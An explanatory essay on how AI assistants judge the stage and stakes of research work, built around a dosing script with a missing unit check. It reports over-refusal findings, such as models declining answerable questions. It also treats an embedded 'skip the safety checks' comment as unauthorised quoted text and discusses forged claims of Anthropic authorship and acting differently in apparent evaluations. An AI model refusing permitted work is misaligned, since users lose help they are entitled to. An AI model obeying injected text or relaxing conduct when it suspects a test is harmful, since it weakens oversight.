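# How AI assistants infer the stage of research work and what is at stake in it

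## What an assistant must work out, and what it can see

AI assistants are conversational programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that answer questions and work on the text, code or data users give them. Researchers bring them work at every stage, from a vague idea to a manuscript due that evening. To answer well, an assistant has to judge how far along the work is and how much harm a mistake in it could do, and users often don't tell it either of these things. Few studies have tested the two judgements together in research conversations. Most of the evidence comes from related settings such as story writing, medical dialogue and coding.

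*How Software Engineering Students Use LLMs to Write Research Papers* (2026) shows, from students' own accounts, that they ask assistants for help at both the start and the end of a project. Students described the assistants as brainstorming partners that helped them explore topics and find a research question. Several also described a "final editor" that polished the text before submission. Some asked whether a reader could understand and reproduce their research procedures.

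### One request, four good replies

Suppose a researcher pastes in the methods section of a paper and a short script that computes drug doses from body weight, and writes "Can you look this over?" The script takes a weight, multiplies it by 15 milligrams per kilogram and prints the dose. It never checks whether the weight is in kilograms or pounds. A child of 20 kilograms weighs about 44 pounds, so a nurse who types in pounds gets a dose of 660 milligrams where 300 was right. (The case is an illustration, and so are its numbers.)

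The reply the researcher needs depends on the stage of her work. If she is exploring, she has not committed to the approach and may want to know whether dosing by weight suits this drug at all. She is using the script to think the idea through and may throw it away tomorrow. A good reply discusses the idea and mentions the missing unit check in one line.

If she is drafting, she has settled on the approach and is turning it into text and code that will still change a good deal. The reply should then focus on the gaps that would cause the most trouble if found later, such as a methods section that never explains how staff weighed the patients or a script with no upper limit on the dose. It should also put the unit check near the top and leave out comma corrections.

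Finalising means she intends to change little more before other people see the work. Proposals to redesign the trial are mostly unhelpful at this point, unless the design has a flaw serious enough to hold the paper back. She needs someone to confirm that the script and the methods section give the same dose per kilogram and round it the same way, and that neither contains errors.

Work is released when others begin to rely on it, through publication, submission, deployment or use. If a ward will use the script to dose patients this afternoon, the reply should open with the unit error and can leave comments on the prose for later. It should advise against using the script until someone has fixed the error and a pharmacist has checked the script's output against doses calculated by hand.

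The assistant mentions the unit error in all four replies. The replies differ in how prominently it appears, how much else they include, and whether the assistant advises her to stop.

*METIS* (Kumar, Trehan and Chopra, 2026) is an AI research mentor for undergraduates built on the same principle. It divides work on a paper into six stages: no idea yet, an idea, a research plan, a first draft, a second draft and a final version. It checks an early idea for novelty, feasibility and risk, and comments on experiment design and robustness in a first draft. For a final version, it helps choose a venue and provides a compliance checklist. On 90 test prompts, 15 for each stage, AI judges preferred METIS to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 71% of comparisons and to GPT-5 in 54%, excluding ties.

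That is modest support for fitting advice to the stage. Kumar and colleagues treat the result against GPT-5 as directional rather than definitive. METIS also had research guidelines that the other two systems lacked, and its advantage was largest at the three later stages, where the prompts came with a paper attached. Nobody has yet removed the part of METIS that infers the stage and measured how well the rest performs.

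### Stakes are a separate question

The stakes of a piece of work are how bad the consequences of an error would be, how hard they would be to reverse, and who would bear them. In the dosing example, an overdose can injure or kill. Reversibility depends on where the error ends up, since an author can correct a wrong figure in a published paper but nobody can take back a dose that a child has swallowed. The patient bears the harm, despite never having seen the script or had a say in its use. Work is safety-critical when an error in it could injure or kill people or cause comparable damage, so this script is safety-critical once anyone intends to use it to dose patients.

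Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's published account of how its models should behave, has a similar list of factors for Claude to weigh. They include how severe a harm is, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects, whether they consented, and how vulnerable they are. Anthropic wrote the list for requests that might themselves do harm, but the same considerations apply to deciding how hard to question an honest researcher's draft.

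Anthropic also lists the probability that harm will happen. It is better to keep this separate from stakes, because probability depends partly on the stage of the work. The author, her co-authors and perhaps a journal's referees can still catch an error in an early sketch before it reaches anyone else, while a script that goes live today may get no further checks.

Stage and stakes can therefore vary independently, as four cases show.

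| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Early stage | First ideas for a limerick: offer more ideas | An idea for a rule that decides when a nuclear reactor shuts down: explore it, and point out the assumption that could prove dangerous |
| Late stage | A finished limerick: check the spelling | The dosing script on the day of its first use: lead with the error and advise against use until someone has fixed it |

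An assistant with only one scale, from casual to serious, would misjudge both the limerick and the reactor. The limerick is finished and about to go into a birthday card, but it still needs at most a proofread. The reactor idea can't hurt anyone yet, but if the flaw survived into a design and then into a plant, the harm could be enormous and permanent. A speculative question doesn't call for a safety audit, but the assistant should mention the dangerous assumption while it is still easy to change.

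### Why the stages do not come in a fixed order

Research on writing suggests that a project may move back and forth among the four stages rather than pass through them once in order. The most influential account is a 1981 paper by Linda Flower and John Hayes, which proposed three basic processes. In planning, a writer generates material, organises it and sets goals. In translating, the writer turns those plans into sentences. In reviewing, the writer judges the text and changes it. According to a rereading in *the process of writing* (2026), the paper's central claim was that any of these processes can occur inside any other. For example, a writer may plan in the middle of a sentence, or revise an idea before writing any of it down.

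Hayes later revised the model in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, removing planning, reviewing, and the monitor, which had coordinated the other components. The three-way division is best treated as a convenient set of labels. Writers go back and forth regardless of how many components the model has.

Flower and Hayes described what a writer is doing at a given moment, whereas stage describes the state of the work. Anyone inferring the stage from a conversation can mistake one for the other. A researcher whose paper is due at midnight may ask an open-ended question about her theory. She is planning for that minute, but the paper is as close to release as it was before she asked.

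*Building a Taxonomy and Nomenclature of Collaborative Writing* (Lowry, Curtis and Lowry, 2004) extends this account to teams. It lists seven common activities: brainstorming, converging on what to do with the ideas, outlining, drafting, reviewing, revising and copyediting. Reviewing means reading and annotating a draft for content, grammar and style. Revising means changing the draft in response to those comments, and copyediting is the last pass for consistency. "Can you look this over?" is a request for reviewing, but a team may review a text many times, so an assistant can infer little about the stage from the request.

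Lowry and colleagues still see some order in collaborative writing. On their account, it has a start and an end, and forming the team and planning the document make sense only before the first draft exists. The steps in between are hard to predict, and a group may outline, draft and revise several times before it has a first draft. Stage is therefore worth inferring, because the notion holds for the work as a whole, even if it is a poor guide to what the author will ask next.

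Teamwork can also leave the parts of a project at different stages. Lowry and colleagues describe parallel writing, in which members work on separate parts at the same time, most commonly with one person responsible for each section. In the dosing example, the methods section may be a rough first draft while the script has been running in a clinic since spring. The two need quite different treatment, so an assistant that assigned a single stage to a message containing both would mishandle one of them.

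Some recent writing tools are designed to allow for this back-and-forth. In *COWRITER*, Amar, Lieber and colleagues (2026) adapted the 2004 list into a seven-step workflow for an AI co-author, from defining the goal to a final review. They put the whole workflow into a single set of instructions so that the system could move between steps out of order. They also told it to comply when a user asked for something that did not fit the current step, and then to offer a way back. Their 14 participants wrote blog posts from academic sources, so the study is evidence about a related kind of writing, but its design suggests that a system can keep track of progress without holding the author to a sequence.

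### What the assistant has to go on

A human colleague asked to look over the dosing script would probably know whether the trial had begun. An assistant has only what the product around it supplies, which can include the following:

- The system prompt, meaning instructions that a developer places before the conversation. A hospital might use it to explain that everyone on the service is a ward pharmacist. Anthropic tells Claude to assume that the user may not be able to see these instructions, so the researcher may not know what the developer has already disclosed.
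- The user's messages. Here there is one, of five words.
- Files and pasted text. A methods section with "[insert ethics approval number]" in it is probably not going to a journal tonight.
- Earlier turns of the same conversation. If the researcher asked an hour ago about a journal's word limit, that bears on the stage.
- Stored memory and custom instructions, where the product has them. METIS, for instance, keeps a record of the stage and of the student's constraints from one turn to the next.
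- Tools, such as a web search or access to a folder of code. With the second of these an assistant could look for tests of the script, or for a record of when someone last changed it.

Software inside a text editor can collect much more. *AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) describes a story-writing tool that records typing speed and pauses, deletions, cursor movement and scrolling. The tool combines these with the text of the document to estimate which mental process the writer is engaged in. Text pasted into a chat window has none of this history, so the assistant can't see how long it took to write.

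Some of this material is explicit signals, which are direct statements of stage or stakes by the developer or the user, such as "We start dosing on Monday" or a mode the user has selected. The rest is implicit cues, such as placeholders, file names, deadlines or editing behaviour, which are evidence of stage or stakes that nobody offered as a statement of either. The researcher's five words contain no explicit signal. The script's subject, drug doses, is a strong implicit cue to the stakes, but there is very little evidence of the stage unless the pasted text contains a clue.

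The facts that matter most often lie outside the conversation. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a companion to its published rules for its models, OpenAI acknowledges that an assistant "can only rely on what's observable in the current interaction". The assistant usually cannot see the user's full situation or intent, how its answer will be used, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. OpenAI gives this as one reason for writing explicit policies. The claim comes from experience rather than measurement, but the dosing example supports it. The same message could come from a user in any of several situations. The hospital's prescribing software may reject any dose above a set limit, a pharmacist may check every dose by hand, or a co-author may have found the unit error last week. Or none of this may be true, and the script may be the only check that could stop a typing mistake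 from reaching a patient.

An assistant can learn more about the stage of the work by asking the researcher, but it has to take even a clear answer on trust. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify what users claim about themselves or their intentions.

The assistant therefore has to act on a guess, and a wrong guess can do harm either way. A needless objection can lead a researcher to drop a useful idea they are still unsure of, and Anthropic warns Claude against treating an unhelpful reply as automatically safe. A flaw the assistant misses can end up in a published paper or, with this script, affect a patient.

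## Signals that developers and users state outright

An assistant has less to guess when the developer or user tells it how far the work has progressed or what an error in it would do. The developer can do this in the system prompt, before the conversation starts, and the user can do it by selecting a mode or adding a sentence to the message. In the dosing example, neither the developer nor the user has done so.

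### System prompts

The developer writes the system prompt before a user arrives, so it can describe the people the product is for and the work they usually bring, but not the particular file a user later pastes in.

Anthropic develops its own chat app and publishes the instructions it gives Claude there. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains the version of 9 November 2026 (the title is in Indonesian, the prompt in English). The prompt runs to several thousand words, many of them on tone, politics, mental health, child safety and dangerous requests, but nothing in it concerns the stage of a user's work.

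Anthropic says a little more about stakes in a section on over-the-counter medicines for children, where it warns Claude that a small dosing error can cause real harm to infants and toddlers. If the user has given neither the child's age nor the weight, Claude should ask for both. It should then look for the product's label and, if it can't find one, should not give a number from memory. These instructions apply only when the user "explicitly says" the medicine is for a child, and not to healthcare professionals asking for work.

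Anthropic applies this high-stakes rule only after an explicit signal, so adults who ask about their own headache pills aren't questioned about toddlers. The drawback is that the researcher in the dosing example doesn't trigger the rule, because she never mentions children, even though her script will compute a dose for a child of 20 kilograms. If she adds that she is a hospital pharmacist, the prompt section containing the rule no longer applies. It would not have helped her much anyway, since it deals with reading a label and her problem is in the code. The section is fairly new, as the prompts that Anthropic published for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had nothing on doses.

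Some general instructions suit one stage of research better than another. Anthropic tells Claude to keep replies brief and caveats short, and to explain things at a high level unless the user specifically requests depth. That is about right for a researcher who is exploring. But a researcher who is about to release her script needs to know about every error in it, and Claude may leave some out under these instructions unless she asks for them all.

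The developer of a specialised assistant can supply context that the developer of a general one leaves out. Suppose a hospital builds an assistant for its pharmacy and writes in the system prompt, "Users are ward pharmacists checking dosing tools before the tools go into use." The assistant can then infer much more from the researcher's five words. The work is probably close to release and an error could injure a patient, so the assistant should open its reply with the missing unit check. The prompt still doesn't establish whether this script is one of those tools or something a pharmacist is trying out at home, or who else will check it.

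The hospital would have to write such a line itself. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published prompts cover the Claude website and mobile apps but not the API, the interface through which other companies build products on Claude. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the blogger Willison (2026) regrets that Anthropic also publishes no prompts for Claude Code, its coding tool, or Claude Cowork, its desktop app for office work. Outsiders therefore can't check what Anthropic tells the model about research stage in these products, to which people hand over whole tasks.

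System prompts change what a model does. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the Claude website, where the prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. A system prompt line stating the research stage might have a weaker effect on how a model reviews a manuscript.

Developers can also revise what they have declared. In May 2026, Anthropic began to accept system messages partway through a conversation, starting with Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, 2026). The hospital's software could send one when a pharmacist moves the script from a test folder to the live system. Without such an update, the original statement can go out of date during the conversation.

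### Declared modes

A declared mode is a setting or instruction by which the user says what kind of help she wants, such as planning, brainstorming or strict review. The developer decides which modes exist and what instructions the model gets in each, and the user picks one, often knowing only its name.

Many settings don't indicate the stage of the research. Anthropic lists web search, deep research, file creation, memory and searching past chats among the features users can switch on in Claude's chat app, along with preferences for tone and writing style. Someone who switches on deep research presumably wants a thorough search, but they could be scoping a first idea or checking the references of a finished paper.

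Modes named after a kind of help are more informative. The four below are generic illustrations and do not describe any company's product.

| Mode the user selects | What it suggests about stage | What it leaves open in the dosing example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Nobody has carried out the next step yet | Whether the script she wants to change is already in use on a ward |
| Study | She wants to understand the work, which may never leave her desk | Whether she is a student nurse who will use the script on a placement tomorrow |
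| Strict review | The work is complete enough to criticise | Who will rely on it, and when |
| Check before submission | The paper is at the finalising stage and release is close | Whether the script is for patients or only illustrates the method |

A planning mode is the easiest signal to misread because it shows only what kind of help the user wants next. A hospital programmer who selects it before reworking a live script is starting a change to software that was released long ago. An assistant that took "planning" to mean "early and harmless" might discuss elegant ways to restructure the code and never ask how the ward will calculate doses during the changeover.

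A study mode indicates the user's purpose more than the stage of her work. If the researcher selects it, a good reply might lead her to the unit error with a question ("What happens if someone types 44?") instead of correcting the line. That is sound teaching if the script is an exercise, but if a nurse will use it in an hour, the assistant should state the error outright. The assistant can't tell from the mode's name which situation it is in.

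A request to check work before submission is the best evidence of its stage, because people rarely ask for this with new ideas. It gives almost no evidence of the stakes, since poetry competitions and journals that publish drug trials both have submission deadlines.

A mode works best as a default that the user can override, like the steps in Amar and colleagues' writing assistant. If a researcher in a brainstorming mode asks whether 660 milligrams is safe for a child, the assistant should answer directly.

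### Statements in the message

What the user writes is the most specific of the three because it can be about this script on this day. The assistant learns from "We start dosing on Monday" that there is a release date and that patients are involved. It should therefore give the reply suited to release, opening with the unit error and advising against using the script until someone has fixed it. The user may mean that they will dose patients with this script, or that they will use the hospital's usual software for dosing and the script only for the analysis afterwards, and the assistant can cover both possibilities in a sentence.

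Other statements sound just as definite and settle less:

- "It's only a draft." This could be a first attempt or the version her co-authors approved yesterday. It also covers whatever she had in mind when she wrote it, which may be the methods section and not the script.
- "This is the final version." Final for whom? She may mean that it is ready for her supervisor, who will want changes.
- "It's just for a paper." The paper may be some way from any patient, but readers can copy a script from its supplement, and they won't see this conversation.
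- "Be brutal." This sets the tone of the criticism and gives no evidence of either stage or stakes.

People also state only the stage or only the stakes, and leave the assistant to infer the other. For example, "I'm just playing with an idea" states the stage. It makes immediate harm unlikely, but if the idea is about how much of a drug to give a child, the stakes are high from the start.

When users state the stakes, they mostly do so in words, such as "please be careful, this is for real patients". The assistant then has to decide what being careful requires. Suppose the user asks whether 15 milligrams per kilogram is the right dose for a drug, and the assistant is fairly sure that it is. Whether "fairly sure" is good enough depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

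### The confidence target

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a way to quantify that downside. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can only help on such tests, so developers who train models to do well on them end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" still earns 0, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

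The penalty looks odd, but it makes the best policy very simple. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. On average, answering earns

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Saying "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should answer only when this amount is above 0. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, does not change the sign and leaves

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t.

This is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. The model should therefore answer only if its confidence exceeds the target.

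With t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, and with t = 0.9 it costs 9. Say the assistant is 80% sure that 15 milligrams per kilogram is right (an invented figure). At t = 0.5, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points on average, so it should answer. At t = 0.9, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should say that it doesn't know. The assistant is equally sure in both cases, and the stated cost of an error changes what it should do. (Kalai and colleagues also mention t = 0.75 and give its penalty as 2. By their own formula it is 3.)

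The rule treats "I don't know" as free. Often it isn't: a nurse who gets no answer still has a child to treat. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, a set of 15,000 test questions, put a price on silence as well. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L, and refusing a question that the model had enough information to answer loses C. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average and refusing earns −C, so the model should answer when

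p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L).

If refusing carries no penalty and an error carries a penalty of 9, the threshold is 9/10, the same as before. If the penalty for refusing, C, is 2, the main setting in *UtilityBench*, the threshold falls to 7/10, and an assistant that is 80% sure should now answer. High stakes raise the threshold, but they don't always favour refusing, because someone may badly need the answer.

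Both formulas fit a quiz better than a review. An assistant reviewing a script makes many separate claims and can be more confident in some than in others. It can report that it is certain the script never checks units but doubtful about the 15 milligrams. The arithmetic is also reversed for warnings. If the assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that a line contains a dangerous error, staying quiet is the risky choice, so higher stakes should make it more willing to speak up.

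### Whether models act on stated stakes

Stating the stakes helps only if the model takes them into account. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* with multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, MMLU (a broad general test) and GPQA (a graduate-level science test). They told six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google how many points a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal were worth, and instructed them to score as high as possible. In the riskiest of the four main settings, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 8 and a refusal scored 0, so a model should answer only when it is more than 8/9 (about 89%) sure.

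The models barely adjusted when the prompt stated the points. Their average score on the science questions in that setting was −3.66 without the points in the prompt and −3.47 with them, on a scale where answering everything correctly scores 1 and refusing every question scores 0. Wu and colleagues also tried an extreme case where a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so there was never a reason to answer, and the models refused between 6% and 42% of the time.

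The models could do the arithmetic when that was the whole task. When Wu and colleagues replaced the exam question with a bare gamble carrying the same points, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time in that extreme case. But when a model had to answer a question, judge its own confidence and weigh the points all at once, it sometimes skipped the last step. In one response, the model put its confidence at 95% and then argued that the possible loss of 8 points outweighed the gain, although answering would have earned 0.55 points on average.

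Models scored better when Wu and colleagues split the task into three successive prompts, in which the model answered, rated its confidence, and then decided whether to submit the answer. The average score on the science questions rose from −3.47 to −1.31, a large gain, but still worse than refusing every question. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, also did much better. When stakes were low, though, the option to refuse lowered scores slightly, because the models skipped questions where even a random guess would have gained points on average.

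Those models are all old now, and newer results are mixed. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls frontier models, the most capable of their time, "effectively penalty-blind" to penalties stated in the prompt. Kalai and co-authors later tested their own rule on four frontier models and found some response. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that all four declined more questions as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 they all scored worse than if they had declined everything. Moon also cites a test in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. Some models, then, adjust in the right direction when the stakes rise, but not by the right amount.

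Moon's experiment helps to explain why a model can look careful without weighing the stakes. He tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions, with Kalai's rule in the prompt. Adding one line that told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain" raised the share of questions the models declined from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them decline more questions, but the share they declined fell by 0.8 percentage points.

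Without the line, models sometimes declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which makes no sense under any fixed level of confidence. In the worst case, this happened on 40% of a model's questions. Moon also removed the need for self-assessment by telling the models how likely a candidate answer was to be right and asking whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.037. These models are small and far weaker than the ones in commercial assistants, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The warning about method still applies, because someone who saw only the jump from 20% to 91% might have concluded that the models had understood the stakes.

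Wording may matter for AI agents too. In a very small test in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), three models held back more often after an explicit warning than after a factual description of the same risk, but the difference was clear for only one model.

Greater ability does not seem to solve this problem. On *UtilityBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-5. But GPT-5.6 Sol held back on only 62% of the questions that called for a refusal or a clarifying question, compared with 80% for GPT-5. Their overall scores, which count serious errors more heavily, were almost equal, at 0.730 and 0.735. Other AI models estimated how serious each error would be, and humans checked a sample, so small differences in the overall score don't mean much.

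Training is one of two remedies that don't rely on the model interpreting its instructions well. *Honesty over Accuracy* describes training a model with a score of 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a chosen penalty for a wrong answer. Different penalties produced models with different degrees of caution. Models trained on a single fixed penalty did better than one model trained to adapt to whatever penalty it was given. That is encouraging for a hospital that always wants caution, but less so for a general assistant that may be asked for a limerick and, minutes later, a dosing script.

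The other remedy is to have software decide whether the model should answer. The software can read the model's confidence, correct it using questions with known answers, and apply the threshold. This guarantees that raising the threshold never makes the system answer more questions. In Moon's tests, however, a correction fitted on one set of questions worked poorly on another. At t = 0.75 it did worse than the simple "I abstain" line.

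Most of these experiments used questions with a known right answer and stated the stakes as points. Wu and colleagues say they don't know how models would respond to stakes described in ordinary language. But models in these studies responded much more to a named behaviour than to stated stakes, which suggests that the hospital should name the behaviour it wants. An instruction such as "Check units and dose limits before anything else, and advise against clinical use if either is missing" may work better than "This is high-stakes work", which leaves the model to work out what caution requires. The hospital would still need to test the instruction with real scripts, including harmless ones, in case the assistant started to advise against everything.

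### What declarations leave unsettled

An assistant usually can't verify what people say about the stage of their research, but most have no reason to misstate it, so the assistant can generally take them at their word. Verification matters more when a false statement would get someone help with something dangerous. For weapons and malicious code, Anthropic instructs Claude to disregard the stated purpose, so inventing one doesn't help. Anthropic also warns Claude that users can add text to their own messages that claims to come from Anthropic. When the work is honest, understating the stakes is worse than overstating them. A researcher who says a script is for patients when it is really an exercise gets a stricter review than she needed, but if she says it is an exercise and a ward uses it, a lenient review may miss an error that harms a patient.

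Declarations are also coarse. "Draft" and "review mode" cover a whole message or session, but the dosing example contains a methods section and a script that may be months apart in readiness. Many requests come with no declaration. People are used to asking colleagues who know the background, and it may not occur to them that the assistant doesn't. When a declaration conflicts with the pasted text, the assistant may have to ask.

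Users can also be honest about the stakes and still be wrong. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect likely real-world harm, but they call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the people using it. The researcher may know very little about the application or its users. She may think of her script as one line of multiplication and write "nothing important, just a quick check" because she never considered that a nurse might enter a weight in pounds. If she had, the script would probably already check the units.

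A researcher's statements about the stage of her work are more reliable than her statements about its stakes. She knows better than anyone whether her paper is being submitted tonight, but the harm her script could do can depend partly on flaws she hasn't noticed, which the assistant can look for in the code. The assistant can therefore believe her when she says the script is an early sketch, and keep its reply exploratory. But if the script calculates a dose, the assistant should check that calculation even if she says little depends on it.

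## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's published guidance asks of models

When neither the developer nor the user says how far the work has got, an assistant uses the defaults its company trained into it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish guidance on what those defaults should be, in the Model Spec and Claude's constitution respectively.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and again on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The December changes mostly concerned teenagers, and the August ones clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. A much larger rewrite followed on 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects such announcements, lists no later revision up to late November. Anthropic published a rewritten constitution for Claude in January 2026.

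OpenAI built the October rewrite of its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Two of these, harm minimisation and care, bear on stakes. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, and care includes following professional norms and doing work people can rely on. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company rewrote the spec because models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

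The Spec describes a goal. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI concedes its current models do not yet fully reflect the new edition. OpenAI runs its own tests, the Model Spec Evals, to measure how closely its models follow the Spec.

### Using context without overusing it

OpenAI wants its models to follow the spirit of a request as well as its wording, and to infer that spirit from contextual cues, background knowledge and the user's history. In long research conversations, it is often hard to tell whether a user is following up on something or has changed the subject. In the October 2025 edition of its guidance, OpenAI (2025) asks models to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant in such cases, guided by common sense and the time between messages. The researcher's question about a journal's word limit is therefore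 good evidence of the stage of her work if she asked it an hour ago, but that evidence becomes much weaker after several months.

OpenAI's guidance gives no authority to text that a user quotes, so a model shouldn't follow instructions in that text unless someone with authority has told it to. Suppose the dosing script contains the comment "draft only, skip the safety checks", which a co-author may have written for a colleague two years ago. The model can treat the comment as evidence about the script's stage, but it shouldn't skip the checks because of it.

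The October 2026 edition has a new subsection on considering context carefully, which also covers what ChatGPT has stored from earlier conversations. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user is comparing job offers. The model may apply a priority the user mentioned before, such as predictable hours, provided that it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The same approach works well for inferring research stage. If the assistant remembers that a researcher was exploring dosing ideas last month, it can write "I'm assuming this is still exploratory", and she can correct it in one short sentence if it's wrong.

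Models also need to judge when a standing instruction applies. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later wants a chocolate fondant, the model should ask one question and then place the order if they confirm. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it should ask nothing, because the instruction wasn't meant to cover that. Similarly, a researcher who once asked for "only big-picture comments, please" was probably thinking of her prose and is unlikely to have wanted the assistant to leave a doubled dose unmentioned.

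These examples are easier than the dosing case. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with its predecessor and complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. That criticism seems fair here. It takes little guidance to see that cupcakes for a school class are fine, but a dosing script with no stated purpose can be read in two ways that call for different replies.

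### When the intent stays unclear

When context doesn't make a request clear, OpenAI's 2025 guidance was to give an answer that works under several readings, or else to make a safe guess, while stating assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. In the dosing example, an answer that works whether she is exploring or about to release the script would start with the missing unit check and add that nobody should use the script on patients until it is fixed. A safe guess would be to assume that the script may be used on a ward, state that assumption, and review the script accordingly.

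The October 2026 edition keeps the general idea. As Mowshowitz describes it, the model should address every reading of an ambiguous question if it can, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative when needed. It should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender may regret. The model can raise the concern, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's decision as the user's actual decision. So an assistant that expects the researcher to want the script held back should tell her why, rather than quietly return a version that refuses to print a dose.

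OpenAI is stricter with agents, models that act through tools, for instance by editing files or sending messages. If a user's goals are unclear, an agent should err on the side of caution and minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. The expected harm of an action is the probability that it is a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do if it were.

Suppose the researcher asks an agent to clean up the folder that holds her script, and, to use invented figures, there is a 5% chance that a ward still runs one of the old versions. Deleting that version would take 40 hours to fix, so the expected time lost is 0.05 × 40 = 2 hours. Moving it to an archive folder could cause the same confusion, but someone could reverse the move in 10 minutes, so the expected time lost is 30 seconds. The agent is equally uncertain in both cases, but it should archive the file because that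 mistake takes far less time to undo. The calculation leaves out possible harm to a patient while the script was missing, which would strengthen the case for archiving.

In September 2025 OpenAI added two principles for agents. The first, which OpenAI compares to a consultant's scope of work, is that an agent must act only within limits on actions, subgoals and costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. The second is that it should prefer reversible approaches, and minimise and disclose irreversible actions. In an example from the 2026 edition, according to Clubic, an agent booking a business trip to London first proposes a budget of at most $4,000 and a 24-hour limit, which it may not exceed even if doing so would serve the user's interests.

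The 2025 edition distinguished misaligned goals, where the model misunderstands the task, from execution errors, where it understands the task but gets it wrong. This distinction matters for the dosing example, and OpenAI's own example of an execution error was an incorrect medication dosage. An assistant that mistakes a live script for a classroom exercise has misunderstood the task, and asking the user a question might have prevented that. If it multiplies 20 by 15 and gets 400, it has made an execution error that no question would have prevented. The 2026 edition groups both under failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate, which seems better for research review because they have different remedies.

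### What a cue can change, and what needs an explicit request

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, from root rules at the top through system, developer and user instructions to guidelines at the bottom. Each section of the Spec has one of these levels, which determines who can change the behaviour it describes and whether a hint is enough to change it.

| Level of the default | What can change it | In a review of the dosing script |
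|---|---|---|
| Guideline | An explicit request, or context alone | Tone, style, how blunt the criticism sounds |
| User | Only an explicit instruction from the user or someone with more authority | Truthfulness and objectivity |
| Root | Nothing in the conversation, except where the rule names its own exception | Treating side effects as real |

OpenAI's example of a guideline is the default against swearing. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides this default without mentioning swearing, because the request implies it. Implied requests don't override user-level defaults. According to Mowshowitz, both rules remain in the 2026 edition.

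The 2026 edition drops most of the detailed style guidance because OpenAI now relies on the user's feedback and context to tell how they like to be answered. Objectivity remains a firmer default than style. Infobae reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because they seem likely to welcome it. Someone who has told ChatGPT that they are a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision, unless they ask for a partisan reading.

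Under this guidance, if a researcher is plainly playing with an idea, the assistant can infer that she wants a light touch. It may write "one thing to sort out before this goes anywhere near a ward" where a journal reviewer would write "the script is unsafe as it stands". It may also discuss the idea before raising the problem. It may not tell her that the script looks fine, because that would be a false assessment and a relaxed tone is not a request for one. If she explicitly asks for something one-sided, such as the best case for her approach so that she can rehearse for an ethics committee, the assistant can argue that side because both of them know what the text is for.

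Similarly, under OpenAI's 2025 guidance on sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), a model should offer constructive criticism rather than praise when users ask for a critique of their work. The facts in its answer also shouldn't depend on how the question is phrased. A user who writes "I'm really proud of this, can you look it over?" should therefore get the same list of errors as one who writes only "Can you look it over?", though perhaps in kinder words.

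In the 2025 edition, OpenAI told models to express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. It also told them to be more cautious and make their doubts more prominent where a single wrong answer could cause major real-world harm. If a ward is about to use the script and the assistant isn't sure 15 milligrams per kilogram is right for this drug, it should therefore say so near the top and advise checking the figure against the product's official dosing information.

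### Treating side effects as real

One rule in the 2026 edition limits what an agent may conclude from context. OpenAI tells the model to "treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise" (quoted by Mowshowitz), even if the task shows signs of being a simulation, a training run or an evaluation, or if someone describes it as one.

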